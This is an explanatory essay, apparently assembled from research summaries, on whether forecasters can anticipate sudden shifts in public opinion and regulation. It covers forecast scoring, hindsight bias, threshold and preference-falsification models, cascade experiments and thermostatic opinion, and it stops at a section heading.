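# Can forecasters anticipate sudden shifts in public opinion and regulation?

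## What would it mean to anticipate a sudden shift?

Public opinion and government regulation tend to stay stable for years and then change a great deal in a short time. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. The sudden shifts matter to anyone whose plans depend on the law, including cigarette makers, banks and people who now want governments to regulate artificial intelligence, and they usually surprise specialists too. Whether anyone can anticipate them depends partly on the record of past forecasts, which we can check. It also depends on what counts as anticipating a shift, since a forecaster can be right about one part of it and wrong about the rest.

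Finland's turn towards NATO, the Western military alliance, is a clear recent case of a sudden shift. On 19 January 2022 the prime minister, Sanna Marin, said in an interview that an application during her term was "very unlikely" (Reuters, *Finland's PM says NATO membership is 'very unlikely' on her watch*, 2022). A recent newspaper survey had found 28% of Finns for joining and 42% against, and support had long been between 20 and 30% (AFP, *Overwhelming support for NATO bid among Finns*, 2022). Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. By mid-March support had reached 60%, up 34 points since the previous autumn, in a survey that the Finnish think tank EVA had run every year since 1998 (EVA, *Russia's invasion of Ukraine shifted the opinion of a majority of Finns*, 2022). In early May another poll found 76% for and 12% against (Bloomberg, 2022). On 12 May President Niinistö and Marin reversed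 the policy, declaring in their *Joint statement by the President of the Republic and Prime Minister* (2022) that Finland must apply "without delay".

In the January interview, Marin talked at some length about a possible Russian attack on Ukraine, the event that later triggered the shift. She discussed it as a reason for European sanctions and did not connect it with NATO membership.

### Opinion, salience and rules

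Opinion, in the narrow sense, is the side people take on an issue, while salience is how much attention they give it. Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing their country. This method is crude because, as the political science site Good Authority (2024) points out, respondents may name what they think other people worry about. Even so, opinion and salience clearly move differently.

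The economist Hatton compared public opinion on immigration with the issue's salience in 17 European countries between 2002 and 2014. He measured opinion with a survey that asked how many immigrants people would admit, and salience with one that asked for the two most important issues facing the country. The year-to-year correlation between them averaged only 0.1, but it was above 0.6 in Denmark and Finland and below −0.6 in Germany and Sweden. Salience was more volatile in the short run. It followed press coverage and the flow of new arrivals, while opinion followed the total number of immigrants in the country, which changes slowly.

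A forecaster who watches only how many people are for or against something can miss a political upheaval. Support for anti-immigration parties in western Europe had its biggest spike between 2014 and 2016. Yet Dennison and Geddes report in *A Rising Tide?* that over those two years attitudes to immigrants from poorer countries became more favourable in nine of the countries they examined and less favourable in only two. The salience of immigration did rise with the parties' support, but their evidence for that link is a set of simple correlations, which cannot establish what caused what. They interpret the pattern as events activating opposition that already existed among a shrinking part of the population.

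Regulation does not always follow public opinion. Majorities of Americans support gun control, but bills still fail because, according to Good Authority, a small group of opponents cares intensely and votes on the issue. Hatton notes that policy can stay far from what voters prefer for a long time if few of them think the issue is important. A large majority in a poll is therefore weak evidence that a law is coming. A regulatory breakthrough, meaning a new law, rule or court ruling that changes how a state governs a whole field, also needs an official body to act. Finnish opinion moved within weeks and the government within three months, but opinion, salience and rules often change years apart, or one changes and the others never do.

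Polls can also make opinion look settled when it is not, because people may hide an unpopular view (preference falsification) or hold back until enough others have moved (a threshold).

### Four things a forecast can get right

The easiest thing to forecast is the direction of a shift, if one happens. In January 2022, a forecaster could have got the direction right for Finland, because support for NATO membership, though low, had risen eight points since the end of 2019. But a forecast of direction alone has no deadline, so it is of little use to someone deciding whether to hire staff or draft a bill.

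The next thing to forecast is whether a change will come within a stated period. Marin's "very unlikely" was a forecast of this kind, with the end of her term as the deadline. The date is harder to forecast, since a forecaster can be confident that a law will pass within ten years and have no idea which year. The last thing to forecast is the trigger, the event that sets the change off. Political scientists call a sudden and visible trigger, such as a disaster or a scandal, a focusing event.

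A forecaster can be right about some of the four and wrong about others. Marin considered the trigger and still misjudged whether the change would come. A campaigner may be sure, and right, that some scandal will eventually bring reform without being able to say which. A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens first, avoids part of this difficulty. An example is the chance that Finland applies to join NATO within six months if Russia invades Ukraine. A forecaster can judge that well without knowing when, or whether, the invasion will come. Because a forecaster's record can differ across direction, occurrence, date and trigger, the sections that follow judge forecasts on each separately.

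### Scoring a probability

"Very unlikely" is also too vague to score. If Marin meant 20%, the outcome was a mild surprise, but if she meant one in a thousand, it was a serious error. Forecasting researchers therefore ask for numbers, though a single number is still almost impossible to refute. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) gives the example of someone who says there was a 7% chance of nuclear war in the 1960s. Nobody can prove him wrong, because the only estimate the decade refuted was 100%.

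We can check a forecaster's probabilities once she has made many forecasts. She is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and events she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. But calibration alone is not enough. Someone who always forecasts the base rate, meaning how often events of that kind have happened in the past, can be very well calibrated without telling anyone which cases are different.

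The usual single measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Its inventor, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. In its modern form for yes-or-no questions it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the stated probability on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own formula added up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", so his scale ran from 0 to 2.)

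As Brier intended, his formula gives a forecaster her lowest, and therefore best, expected score when she states her real belief. Suppose she believes the chance is q but states p. Her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She can't change the second term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. By the same algebra, a forecaster who cannot tell one case from another does best by stating the base rate every time. In Brier's example, rain fell on 3 occasions out of 10, so the best unvarying forecast was 30%.

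Sudden shifts are rare, which makes forecasters' Brier scores hard to interpret. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Take 100 questions of the form "will this law pass this year?", of which 2 resolve yes. Ada knows the base rate and says 2% every time. She is off by 0.98 on the two laws that pass and by 0.02 on the other 98, so her score is (2 × 0.9604 + 98 × 0.0004) / 100 = 0.0196. Ben follows politics closely. He gives 50% to three laws, one of which passes, and 0% to the rest, including the other law that passes. His score is (3 × 0.25 + 1) / 100 = 0.0175.

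Ada's and Ben's Brier scores differ by only about 0.002, so a reader who saw only the scores would take the two for equals. Yet Ada warned of neither shift, while Ben gave a strong warning of one and raised two false alarms, which for many purposes is a good trade. Ben also missed the other shift completely, and the logarithmic score, another proper score, penalizes that much more heavily. It takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so one event at 0% makes the average infinite. If Ben had said 1% where he said 0%, his Brier score would hardly change (0.0174), and his logarithmic score would be 0.076, fairly clearly better than Ada's 0.098. For rare events, it helps to know which score a study uses, how many of the events got a high probability beforehand, and how many false alarms came with them.

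In the 1880s, weather forecasters faced the problem of how to score forecasts of rare events. John Finley, a lieutenant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued 2,803 forecasts, 100 of them for tornadoes, and claimed an accuracy of at least 95.6%. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* notes that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had said "no tornadoes" every time. His forecasts were still 36% better than chance, according to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre.

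### Hindsight

All of these measures require a probability that somebody wrote down beforehand. Memory is a poor substitute, and Fischhoff's paper provides the classic evidence.

In Fischhoff's main experiment, students in Israel read a short passage on an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the event ended, with a different ending for each group, so three of the four endings were false. Students who read only the passage put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons across the different versions, students who had read an outcome thought it more likely than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.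 The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won found it more relevant than the other groups did that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

Fischhoff then asked a new group to answer as if they did not know the ending. The effect shrank only a little, to 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when he asked students to guess what others who did not know the ending had said. Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people in a related study estimated how likely various results were. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving the results they believed had happened higher probabilities than they had.

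The generality of hindsight bias is now less certain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 work, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two failed ones, in 2024 and 2025. A newer experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the effect, with average judgements of about 61% in hindsight and 50% in foresight. A 2026 study by Blank and colleagues, which Rubin quotes in an essay on preregistration, looked for hindsight bias in how people judge research results and concluded that psychologists had overestimated its generality. We therefore can't assume that everyone who says "I saw it coming" is misremembering. But some are, and nobody can tell which, so a dated document is much stronger evidence than a recollection.

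### Choosing cases by their outcome

Dated forecasts can still mislead if people look them up only after something dramatic has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster with one who had the same information but added a large constant to every forecast. Over all the outcomes, the exaggerator's mean squared error was about ten times higher, at 6.96 against 0.67. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the exaggerator's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. The same thing happens in the worked example if we add a third person, Cal, who says 90% to every question.

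| Forecaster | Brier score, all 100 questions | Brier score, only the 2 laws that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ada (always 2%) | 0.0196 | 0.96 |
| Ben (three at 50%, the rest at 0%) | 0.0175 | 0.63 |
| Cal (always 90%) | 0.794 | 0.01 |

A journalist who looks for the person who predicted the two laws will find Cal. Lerch and colleagues note that after the 2008 financial crisis, the press credited the economists who had predicted it with superior powers of prediction. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Fang argue that a correct call on an extreme event may be a sign of poor judgement, because people who make wild forecasts are the most likely to get one right. Their evidence comes from two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. The remedy is to group cases by what the forecaster said and then check what happened.

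Historians and political scientists who pick their cases because a shift occurred run into the same problem. Scholars had noticed that fast-growing countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil all kept labour unions under tight control, and inferred that controlling labour helps growth. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Barbara Geddes (1990) scored labour repression across developing countries, including slow-growing ones, and the relationship vanished. Many countries that repressed their unions stayed poor. The fast-growing countries alone could never have supported the theory, though Geddes did not claim to have refuted it, since a fuller analysis might still support it.

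A study of famous reforms can lead to the same mistake. Even if every major safety law in some field followed a disaster, we could not tell from those laws how often disasters lead to laws, because the disasters after which nothing happened are left out. It is also not obvious which cases to include in the comparison. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, treats the choice of comparison group as crucial and complains that scholars often argue about it without addressing each other's points. For sudden shifts, the useful comparisons are near misses, when the usual signs were present and informed people expected a breakthrough that did not come. These are harder to find because a bill that died leaves fewer records than a law. The historical sections on tobacco, the environment, finance and civil rights each include one. Four cases are far short of the representative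 sample Geddes would want, but they let us check whether the signs that people now remember as warnings were also present when nothing followed.

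## Why can public opinion flip without warning?

One answer is that people watch each other before they act or speak, so private opinion in a country can stay hidden for years and then surface suddenly. Sociologists and economists have modeled this, and their models explain why even a careful survey could miss a change that is about to happen.

### A hundred people in a square

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes people choosing between two actions, such as joining a riot or staying out of it. Each person has a threshold, the share of the group that must join before he will, which reflects his costs and benefits. Arrest becomes less likely as a riot grows, so a cautious person waits for a large crowd, while an instigator has a threshold of zero and starts alone. The model also applies to strikes, the adoption of birth control and walking out of a boring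 lecture.

Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, 2 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins in and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the two crowds are almost identical.

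His general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops at the first share r for which F(r) = r.

A neat row of thresholds from 0 to 99 is artificial, so Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. As long as the spread of the curve (its standard deviation) is below about 12.2 points, no more than about six people in 100 join. Just above 12.2, nearly everyone does. Applying his rule to a very large population, with a spread of 12 points and then of 13, gives these figures:

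| Step | Share joined, spread of 12 | Share joined, spread of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 4 | 3% | 7% |
| 8 | 4% | 16% |
| 10 | 4% | 45% |
| 12 | 4% | 100% |

At step 4, both populations have a small protest. In one population the protest stays that size, while in the other it grows to include 16% of people by step 8 and everyone by step 12.

A pollster would find it hard to tell whether a population's spread of thresholds is above or below 12.2. Even if 1,000 people knew their exact thresholds and reported them honestly, the survey would measure the spread only to within about half a point either way, so a true spread of 12 could easily look like one above 12.2. Real people can't report such numbers anyway. Granovetter calls thresholds behavioural dispositions, which are difficult to measure before the behaviour occurs, and he thinks a person's threshold varies with the situation.

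Luck matters too. If crowds of 100 gather at random from a city whose thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99%, about half will have no instigator or nobody willing to follow him, so at most one person will riot. Two identical cities can therefore have very different histories. How often riots happen is easier to forecast than which incident will start one. If each incident has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a city with ten incidents has a 65% chance of at least one large riot. Granovetter suggests this may be why the size of a US city's Black population was the best statistical predictor of its riots in the 1960s, since more people meant more incidents.

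### Private and public preferences

The economist Timur Kuran applied similar reasoning to revolutions. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, starts from the observation that several great revolutions surprised even their leaders, and he explains this by preference falsification. In his model a person's private preference, x, runs from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and is what he would express in a secret ballot. What he says in public depends on how others will treat him and on how much he minds lying. If he expects a share S of the public to side openly with the opposition, then

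value of backing the government = G(1 − S) + H(1 − x)

value of backing the opposition = O(S) + H(x)

where G and O are the social rewards that each side gives its supporters, which grow with its size, and H is the satisfaction of being honest. His threshold is the value of S at which the two are equal. The people who hate the government most have the lowest thresholds. The benefits of living under a new government appear nowhere in the sum, because one person's voice is too small to bring it about.

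In one of Kuran's examples, public opposition to the government is stable at either 0% or 100%, with a tipping point at 20%. If people come to expect that 19% will oppose the government openly, open opposition falls back to zero, but if they expect 21%, it grows until everyone joins. Kuran measures a society's "revolutionary potential" as the size of the possible change minus the push needed to start it, which here is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In another example, the push needed is 0.5 and opposition would stop growing at 0.8, so the potential is 0.3. The two societies look the same from outside because nobody in either openly opposes the government.

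A change in what people expect of each other, or in rewards and punishments, can start the cascade. Growing private discontent cannot start it alone, because each unhappy person is still waiting for the others. This is one reason hardship is a poor guide to unrest. Kuran cites a study of France from 1830 to 1960 that found no correlation between collective violence and mass discontent.

An ordinary poll records what people will tell an interviewer. Where an opinion carries a penalty, the preferences they express publicly may differ from the ones they hold privately. People hide their views from their neighbours for the same reason, so neighbours misjudge each other too.

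A small event can start a cascade because the discontent is already there. In Petrograd on 23 February 1917 (by the Russian calendar of the time), people were queuing for food because of rumours of a shortage, 20,000 workers were in the streets after a lockout, off-duty soldiers were looking for distraction, and women left their factories early to march for Women's Day. Within four days the combined crowd had brought down a dynasty that had ruled for three centuries. Three days before it fell, the British ambassador cabled home that the day's disorders were "nothing serious". For the revolutions in France and Iran, Kuran gives much of the credit to a loosening of repression, which made it safer to be among the first to speak out.

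There is good evidence that such events surprise people. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would manage to put down the unrest. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) extended the argument to the fall of communism in eastern Europe. In early 1990 he had a German polling institute ask East Germans whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year earlier. About three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise, even though hindsight bias should have pushed them to say they had expected it. West Germans, who had no secret police to fear, did little better on a related question. According to survey figures published by the German Historical Institute, 23% of them in 1989 thought Germany would reunite in the foreseeable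 future, up from 7% in 1983. Another 33% said no and 44% were unsure. Germany reunited in October 1990.

Kuran gives several reasons, besides hindsight bias, why an upheaval looks inevitable afterwards. Once people can speak safely, they air their grievances all at once, and a historian can fit almost any theory to them. Latecomers also exaggerate how early they turned against the old order. Writers look for causes as large as the effect, so they prefer economic trends to a ruler's misjudgement. Some blamed the Iranian revolution on the fall in oil revenue after 1975, but Kuran points out that economic shocks in the 1970s also hurt groups in Turkey, Brazil and India, where no revolution followed.

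### Cascades of alarm

The revolutions Kuran studied took place mostly under governments that punished dissent. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), he and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the idea to democracies and to everyday hazards such as chemicals. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of examples, a mental shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. When a few people voice alarm, others hear more examples, find the danger more plausible and voice alarm themselves. Some join because they take the others' concern as evidence, while others join, or keep their doubts to themselves, because they don't want to seem callous about people's health. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who deliberately start these cascades, including activists, journalists and companies attacking a rival's product.

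One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In February 1989 an environmental group and the television programme *60 Minutes* warned that it could cause cancer in children. Apple sales fell sharply, and within months the manufacturer withdrew Alar from food use in the United States. Kuran and Sunstein think the alarm was far out of proportion to the risk, but they accept that a cascade can also draw attention to a danger officials had neglected.

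Unlike in Kuran's revolutions, some people in an alarm cascade actually change their minds, because they have learned something or think they have. They weren't hiding an opinion beforehand, so even a poll that everyone answered honestly a month earlier would not have detected the coming change. Kuran and Sunstein also chose their cases because the alarm spread, so the cases can't be used to estimate what share of alarms do.

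### Cascades in the laboratory

Experimenters, unlike historians, can run the same society several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website on which 14,341 people could listen to and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads. Seeing the download counts made the hits bigger, and different songs became hits in different worlds. One song that ranked 26th among people who chose alone came first in one world and 40th in another. Taste still limited the results, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did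 well.

*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola et al., 2018) tested how large a committed minority must be to overturn a custom. The experimenters put 194 people into ten online groups and paid them to agree, in pairs, on a name for a person in a photograph. After each group had settled on one name, the experimenters added confederates who always used a different one. The rest of the group switched to the new name when confederates made up about 25% or more of the group, but not when they made up less. In one case, a single extra confederate determined whether the group switched.

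*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) reports the most direct test of forecasting, an experiment with 1,020 students in 54 "societies", most with 20 members. In each round, students met in random pairs and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and blue became the norm. Then the students' payoffs changed to favour green, at random and one student after another, until everyone would have been better off if all had switched. But two students who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger for the one whose colour was less common in the society, so the first to switch lost most.

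The tipping point in this set-up follows from the payoffs:

tipping point = 0.5 − 0.5 × (b / p)

where b is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and p is the largest possible penalty. The threshold model implied that societies would change if their tipping point was below about 35% and stay stuck if it was above. The results fitted closely:

| How the tipping point was set | Tipping point | Societies that changed |
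|---|---|---|
| By the experimenters, with a smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| By the experimenters, with a larger gain | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| By the experimenters, as the baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| By the students, who chose the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |

The model was right about 23 of these 24 societies, or 96%. Andreoni and colleagues had estimated two of its parameters from the students' behaviour, which inflates the figure, but the model also did well when they fitted it to half of the conditions and tested it on the others. It was also right about Centola's groups.

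These experimenters had knowledge and control that no forecaster of a real society has. They set the gain and the penalty, so they could calculate the tipping point before anyone played. They chose how fast preferences would change and told every student the rate. They knew that all the students had started on blue, that each could meet any other, and that no outside event would interrupt. They could also run each condition six times. A forecaster of public opinion on smoking or banking sees only one run and has to guess what people stand to lose by speaking first.

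The other 30 societies show how much a forecast can depend on one of those guesses. All of them had the same tipping point, 43%, at which none of the baseline societies had changed. The experimenters altered something else, usually what students could learn about each other. When the students voted in a poll on which colour they preferred, five of six societies abandoned blue. When the instructions described what most people in other societies had come to prefer, four of six did. When students got faster news of what others were choosing, only one of six did, perhaps because the news showed would-be instigators how alone they were. Across the five conditions, 16 of 30 societies changed, so someone who knew the payoffs exactly and predicted from the baseline that none would change would have been wrong about more than half of them.

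### Measuring what people hide

Survey researchers can estimate how many people hold an opinion that they won't state openly. One method is the list experiment, which splits the sample at random. People in one half see a list of, say, four harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the other half see the same list plus the sensitive statement. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has revealed whether they do. This method is less precise than a direct question. With 1,000 respondents and answers that typically vary by one item, its margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, compared with three.

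*Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach, Marquardt and colleagues, 2017) used the method in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for President Putin at about 80%, within ten points of what people said when asked directly. This gave forecasters evidence against the idea that most of his support was pretence. Such a survey cannot show how many supporters would abandon him if they saw others doing so.

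*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports an experiment with 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many of the others in the room agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Of those men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. Some months later, the informed men's wives were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

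This comes close to measuring Kuran's revolutionary potential. Before any visible change, it showed a hidden majority and a mistaken belief that was holding people back. It did not show whether or when anyone would correct that belief nationwide, and it could not predict what the government would do.

Some of eastern Europe's hidden opinion was on record before 1989 too. Surveys published in 1983 asked people from five communist countries how they would vote in free elections, and the communist parties did badly. The Czechoslovak government ran its own polls, and Kuran quotes its bulletin reminding researchers that the results were "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Anyone who knew the 1983 figures could tell that the regimes were unpopular but not when a revolution would come, because the same figures would have supported a forecast of revolution in any later year.

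Publishing a measurement can also change what it measures, as the Riyadh experiment and the laboratory polls showed. Kuran wrote in 1989 that announcing a high revolutionary potential might set off a revolution or lead the government to act in time to prevent one.

### Is "unpredictable in principle" too strong?

Kuran grew more doubtful over time that revolutions could be forecast. In 1989 he hoped that researchers would soon be able to track revolutionary potential by measuring the gap between private and public preferences, and so improve their forecasts. By 1991 he argued that his theory predicted revolutions would keep surprising the world. *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (Kuran 1995) makes that claim in its title, and appeared in a journal symposium on whether social scientists can predict at all.

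Some sociologists thought Kuran had given up too early. Randall Collins, who contributed to the same symposium, writes in an essay for History News Network that he predicted the anti-Soviet revolutions of 1989–91 using a theory of state breakdown, which looks for the long-term roots of revolutions. He had published a forecast of the Soviet empire's decline by 1986. Jack Goldstone argued in 1995 that the failure to foresee 1989 was avoidable and came partly from poor cooperation between experts. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) take a more statistical approach in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, estimating the risk of revolutions and coups from a leader's health and experience, the state of the economy and existing institutions. Work of this kind can identify fragile states and the direction in which they may break, but it leaves open the date and the trigger.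 That is compatible with Kuran's theory, which says people will miss both.

In theory, large crowds are also more predictable than Granovetter's square suggests. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who occasionally made mistakes, acting a little before their threshold or failing to act after it. They drew 100 random groups of 100 from Granovetter's bell curve at its critical spread. When people made no mistakes, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With an average error rate of about 3%, every group reached full participation within 25 steps, because someone always acted by mistake when the chain would otherwise have stopped. Groups of 1,000 got there in ten steps, while groups of ten stayed unpredictable. In a country of millions, one missing person should therefore matter much less than in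 the square.

But the same mistakes make outcomes less predictable where there are too few instigators. Consistent people reliably do nothing in that case, whereas error-prone people sometimes start a cascade by accident. Macy and Evtushenko think this could explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. Their results also assume that the forecaster knows the distribution of thresholds, which pollsters can't observe.

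The closest thing to a field test is a 1977 dissertation by David Dozier that Granovetter describes. Dozier had data on the month in which each woman in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. He estimated thresholds in 18 villages from the women's characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. When those characteristics explained more than about half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model easily beat ordinary statistical methods, and many of its predictions were almost exactly right. When they explained less, it did worse. Granovetter urges caution because some of the characteristics may have been consequences of adoption. The method also needed data from 18 similar villages that had already been through the change, and national upheavals seldom have that many precedents.

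A deeper objection is that people may have no thresholds until the crisis comes. Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, uses interviews and documents to argue that Iranians in 1978 and 1979 could not predict their own behaviour. Less than four months before the monarchy fell, Mehdi Bazargan, a veteran opponent of the Shah, was still urging Khomeini to accept the Shah's offer of elections. People asked friends and strangers what they were planning to do, and decided from day to day. If Kurzman is right, even a perfectly anonymous survey a year earlier would have failed, because respondents had no settled answer to hide. Much of this evidence is recollection, but hindsight bias would have pushed people to claim they had known what they would do. Kurzman supports one part of the threshold account. In surveys of a Dutch union movement in the 1970s, a West German antinuclear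 movement in the 1980s and the East German revolution, people who expected a larger turnout were more likely to protest themselves.

None of this proves that cascades cause most sudden shifts. Researchers usually infer people's thresholds after the event, when they can find some set that fits almost any outcome. A fair test would measure thresholds beforehand and include cases where discontent was widespread but the cascade failed, such as the Iranian protests of 2009. Kurzman also notes that bandwagon effects seem to be small in ordinary elections, where the ballot is secret and supporting the losing side carries little risk. Most regulation comes out of ordinary politics like this, so preference falsification probably matters most on issues where people fear for their job or reputation if they speak.

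Some sudden shifts don't need people to influence each other. Granovetter borrows the sociologist Max Weber's example of people on a street who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Finland in 2022 looks more like that than like the crowd in the square. Finns had been free to tell pollsters that they wanted to join NATO, so most of those who changed their answer had probably changed their minds, because of an invasion that everybody saw at once. A January poll that asked about membership in the event of a Russian attack, much like a conditional forecast, would probably have predicted opinion in May better than the plain question did, although people are unreliable judges of how they will react to a shock.

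## Do attitudes and laws usually drift or jump?

Public opinion hardly ever moves as fast as it did in Finland, where support for joining NATO rose 34 points in a few months. Page and Shapiro (1992), in *The Rational Public*, followed Americans' policy preferences from the 1930s to 1990 and found them largely stable. They counted a difference between two polls as a change only if it was at least six percentage points. Barabas, in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability*, objects that a fixed cutoff ignores how many people each pollster interviewed and how their answers split. If two pollsters each interview 1,500 people, a move of about 3.6 points from an even split is unlikely to be chance. For a view that one person in ten holds, about two points is enough. Some opinions that were counted as stable had therefore probably drifted a little, though by much less than Finnish opinion on NATO.

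Most of the opinions that American surveys tracked with repeated questions between 1972 and 1994 changed, but usually too slowly to show up clearly in two surveys five years apart. Among the opinions that did change, the median shift from one period of about five years to the next was between 2 and 4 points. The largest was 14.5 points, less than half of the Finnish shift.

### The thermostat

Any one poll question is a noisy measure, and pollsters often drop or reword their questions. Stimson's *Tides of Consent* (2004) therefore uses "policy mood", an index that combines many poll questions into one estimate of whether the public wants the government to do more or less. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, 2021) uses separate mood measures for 27 issues, each covering at least 40 years. On most of these issues, opinion goes up and down but ends up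 roughly where it started.

They explain this with the thermostat model, which the political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed in 1995. People turn the heating up when they are cold and down when they are too warm, without knowing how the boiler works. Similarly, the public asks for less government after policy moves left and for more after it moves right.

Polls can show a shift in opinion even when nobody has changed their mind. A voter who wants the government to spend $100 billion a year on a programme will tell a pollster that it should spend more when it spends $90 billion. If a new government raises the figure to $110 billion, she will say it should spend less. The pollster records a swing to the right, though she still wants $100 billion.

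An obvious weakness of the model is that most people don't follow policy closely enough to know which way it is moving. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that they don't have to, because most Americans know which party holds the White House and that Democrats usually favour more government than Republicans do, and they infer the rest. For example, the public saw President Obama's health care law as liberal because a Democratic president championed it and Democrats passed it. Yet its central feature, a requirement to have insurance, came from a conservative think tank, and the plan resembled one that Mitt Romney, a Republican, had put forward in Massachusetts.

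The thermostatic model helps forecasters predict which way opinion will move. They can expect support for more government to fall on most issues that divide the parties after a Democrat becomes president, and to rise after a Republican does. The model also makes a runaway shift on these issues unlikely, since each move provokes a correction. After campaigners win a new law, support for going further is likely to fall, at least if pollsters ask whether the government should do "more" or "less".

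The thermostat model fails on issues such as space travel and national parks, where the parties mostly agree and voters have no cue to react to. It also fails on race, women's equality and gay rights, including same-sex marriage, where opinion has moved in one direction for decades because some people changed their minds and younger people with different views replaced older ones. Replacement alone is slow. If new adults replace 2% of the adult population each year, and support is 40 points higher among them than among those who died, overall support rises by 0.8 points a year, or 8 points in a decade. If support in polls rises much faster than that, people must also be changing their minds.

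These patterns come from issues that pollsters have asked about for 40 years, and Atkinson and colleagues note that pollsters prefer issues at the centre of party conflict. There are therefore few long records on questions that few people have argued about yet, and sudden shifts on those questions would be the hardest to predict.

### Attention fades faster than opinion

Salience moves much more quickly than attitudes. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) reports a December 2025 poll in which 1,146 American adults named, in their own words, up to five problems that the government should work on in the coming year. Only 4% mentioned abortion or women's rights, down from 16% a year earlier, although *Dobbs v. Jackson* (June 2022), the Supreme Court ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion, was still in force. In 2020, before the ruling, the figure for abortion was 2%. The 12-point drop in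 one year is well outside the poll's 4-point margin of error and several times larger than the usual change in an attitude over five years.

The fading was not immediate. The 16% figure dates from two and a half years after the ruling and a month after a presidential election, which may have kept people's attention on the issue. Mentions of other issues also changed a lot that year. Mentions of the environment fell from 21% to 12%, and mentions of health care rose from 33% to 41% after a long government shutdown over health insurance subsidies. Mentions of inflation fell from 29% to 17% while mentions of the cost of living rose from 8% to 18%, so part of that change was probably people describing the same worry in different words. Mentions of immigration stayed above 40%, so attention does not always fade, though Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that attention to a problem typically follows a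 cycle of alarm and boredom.

### Why laws stay still and then jump

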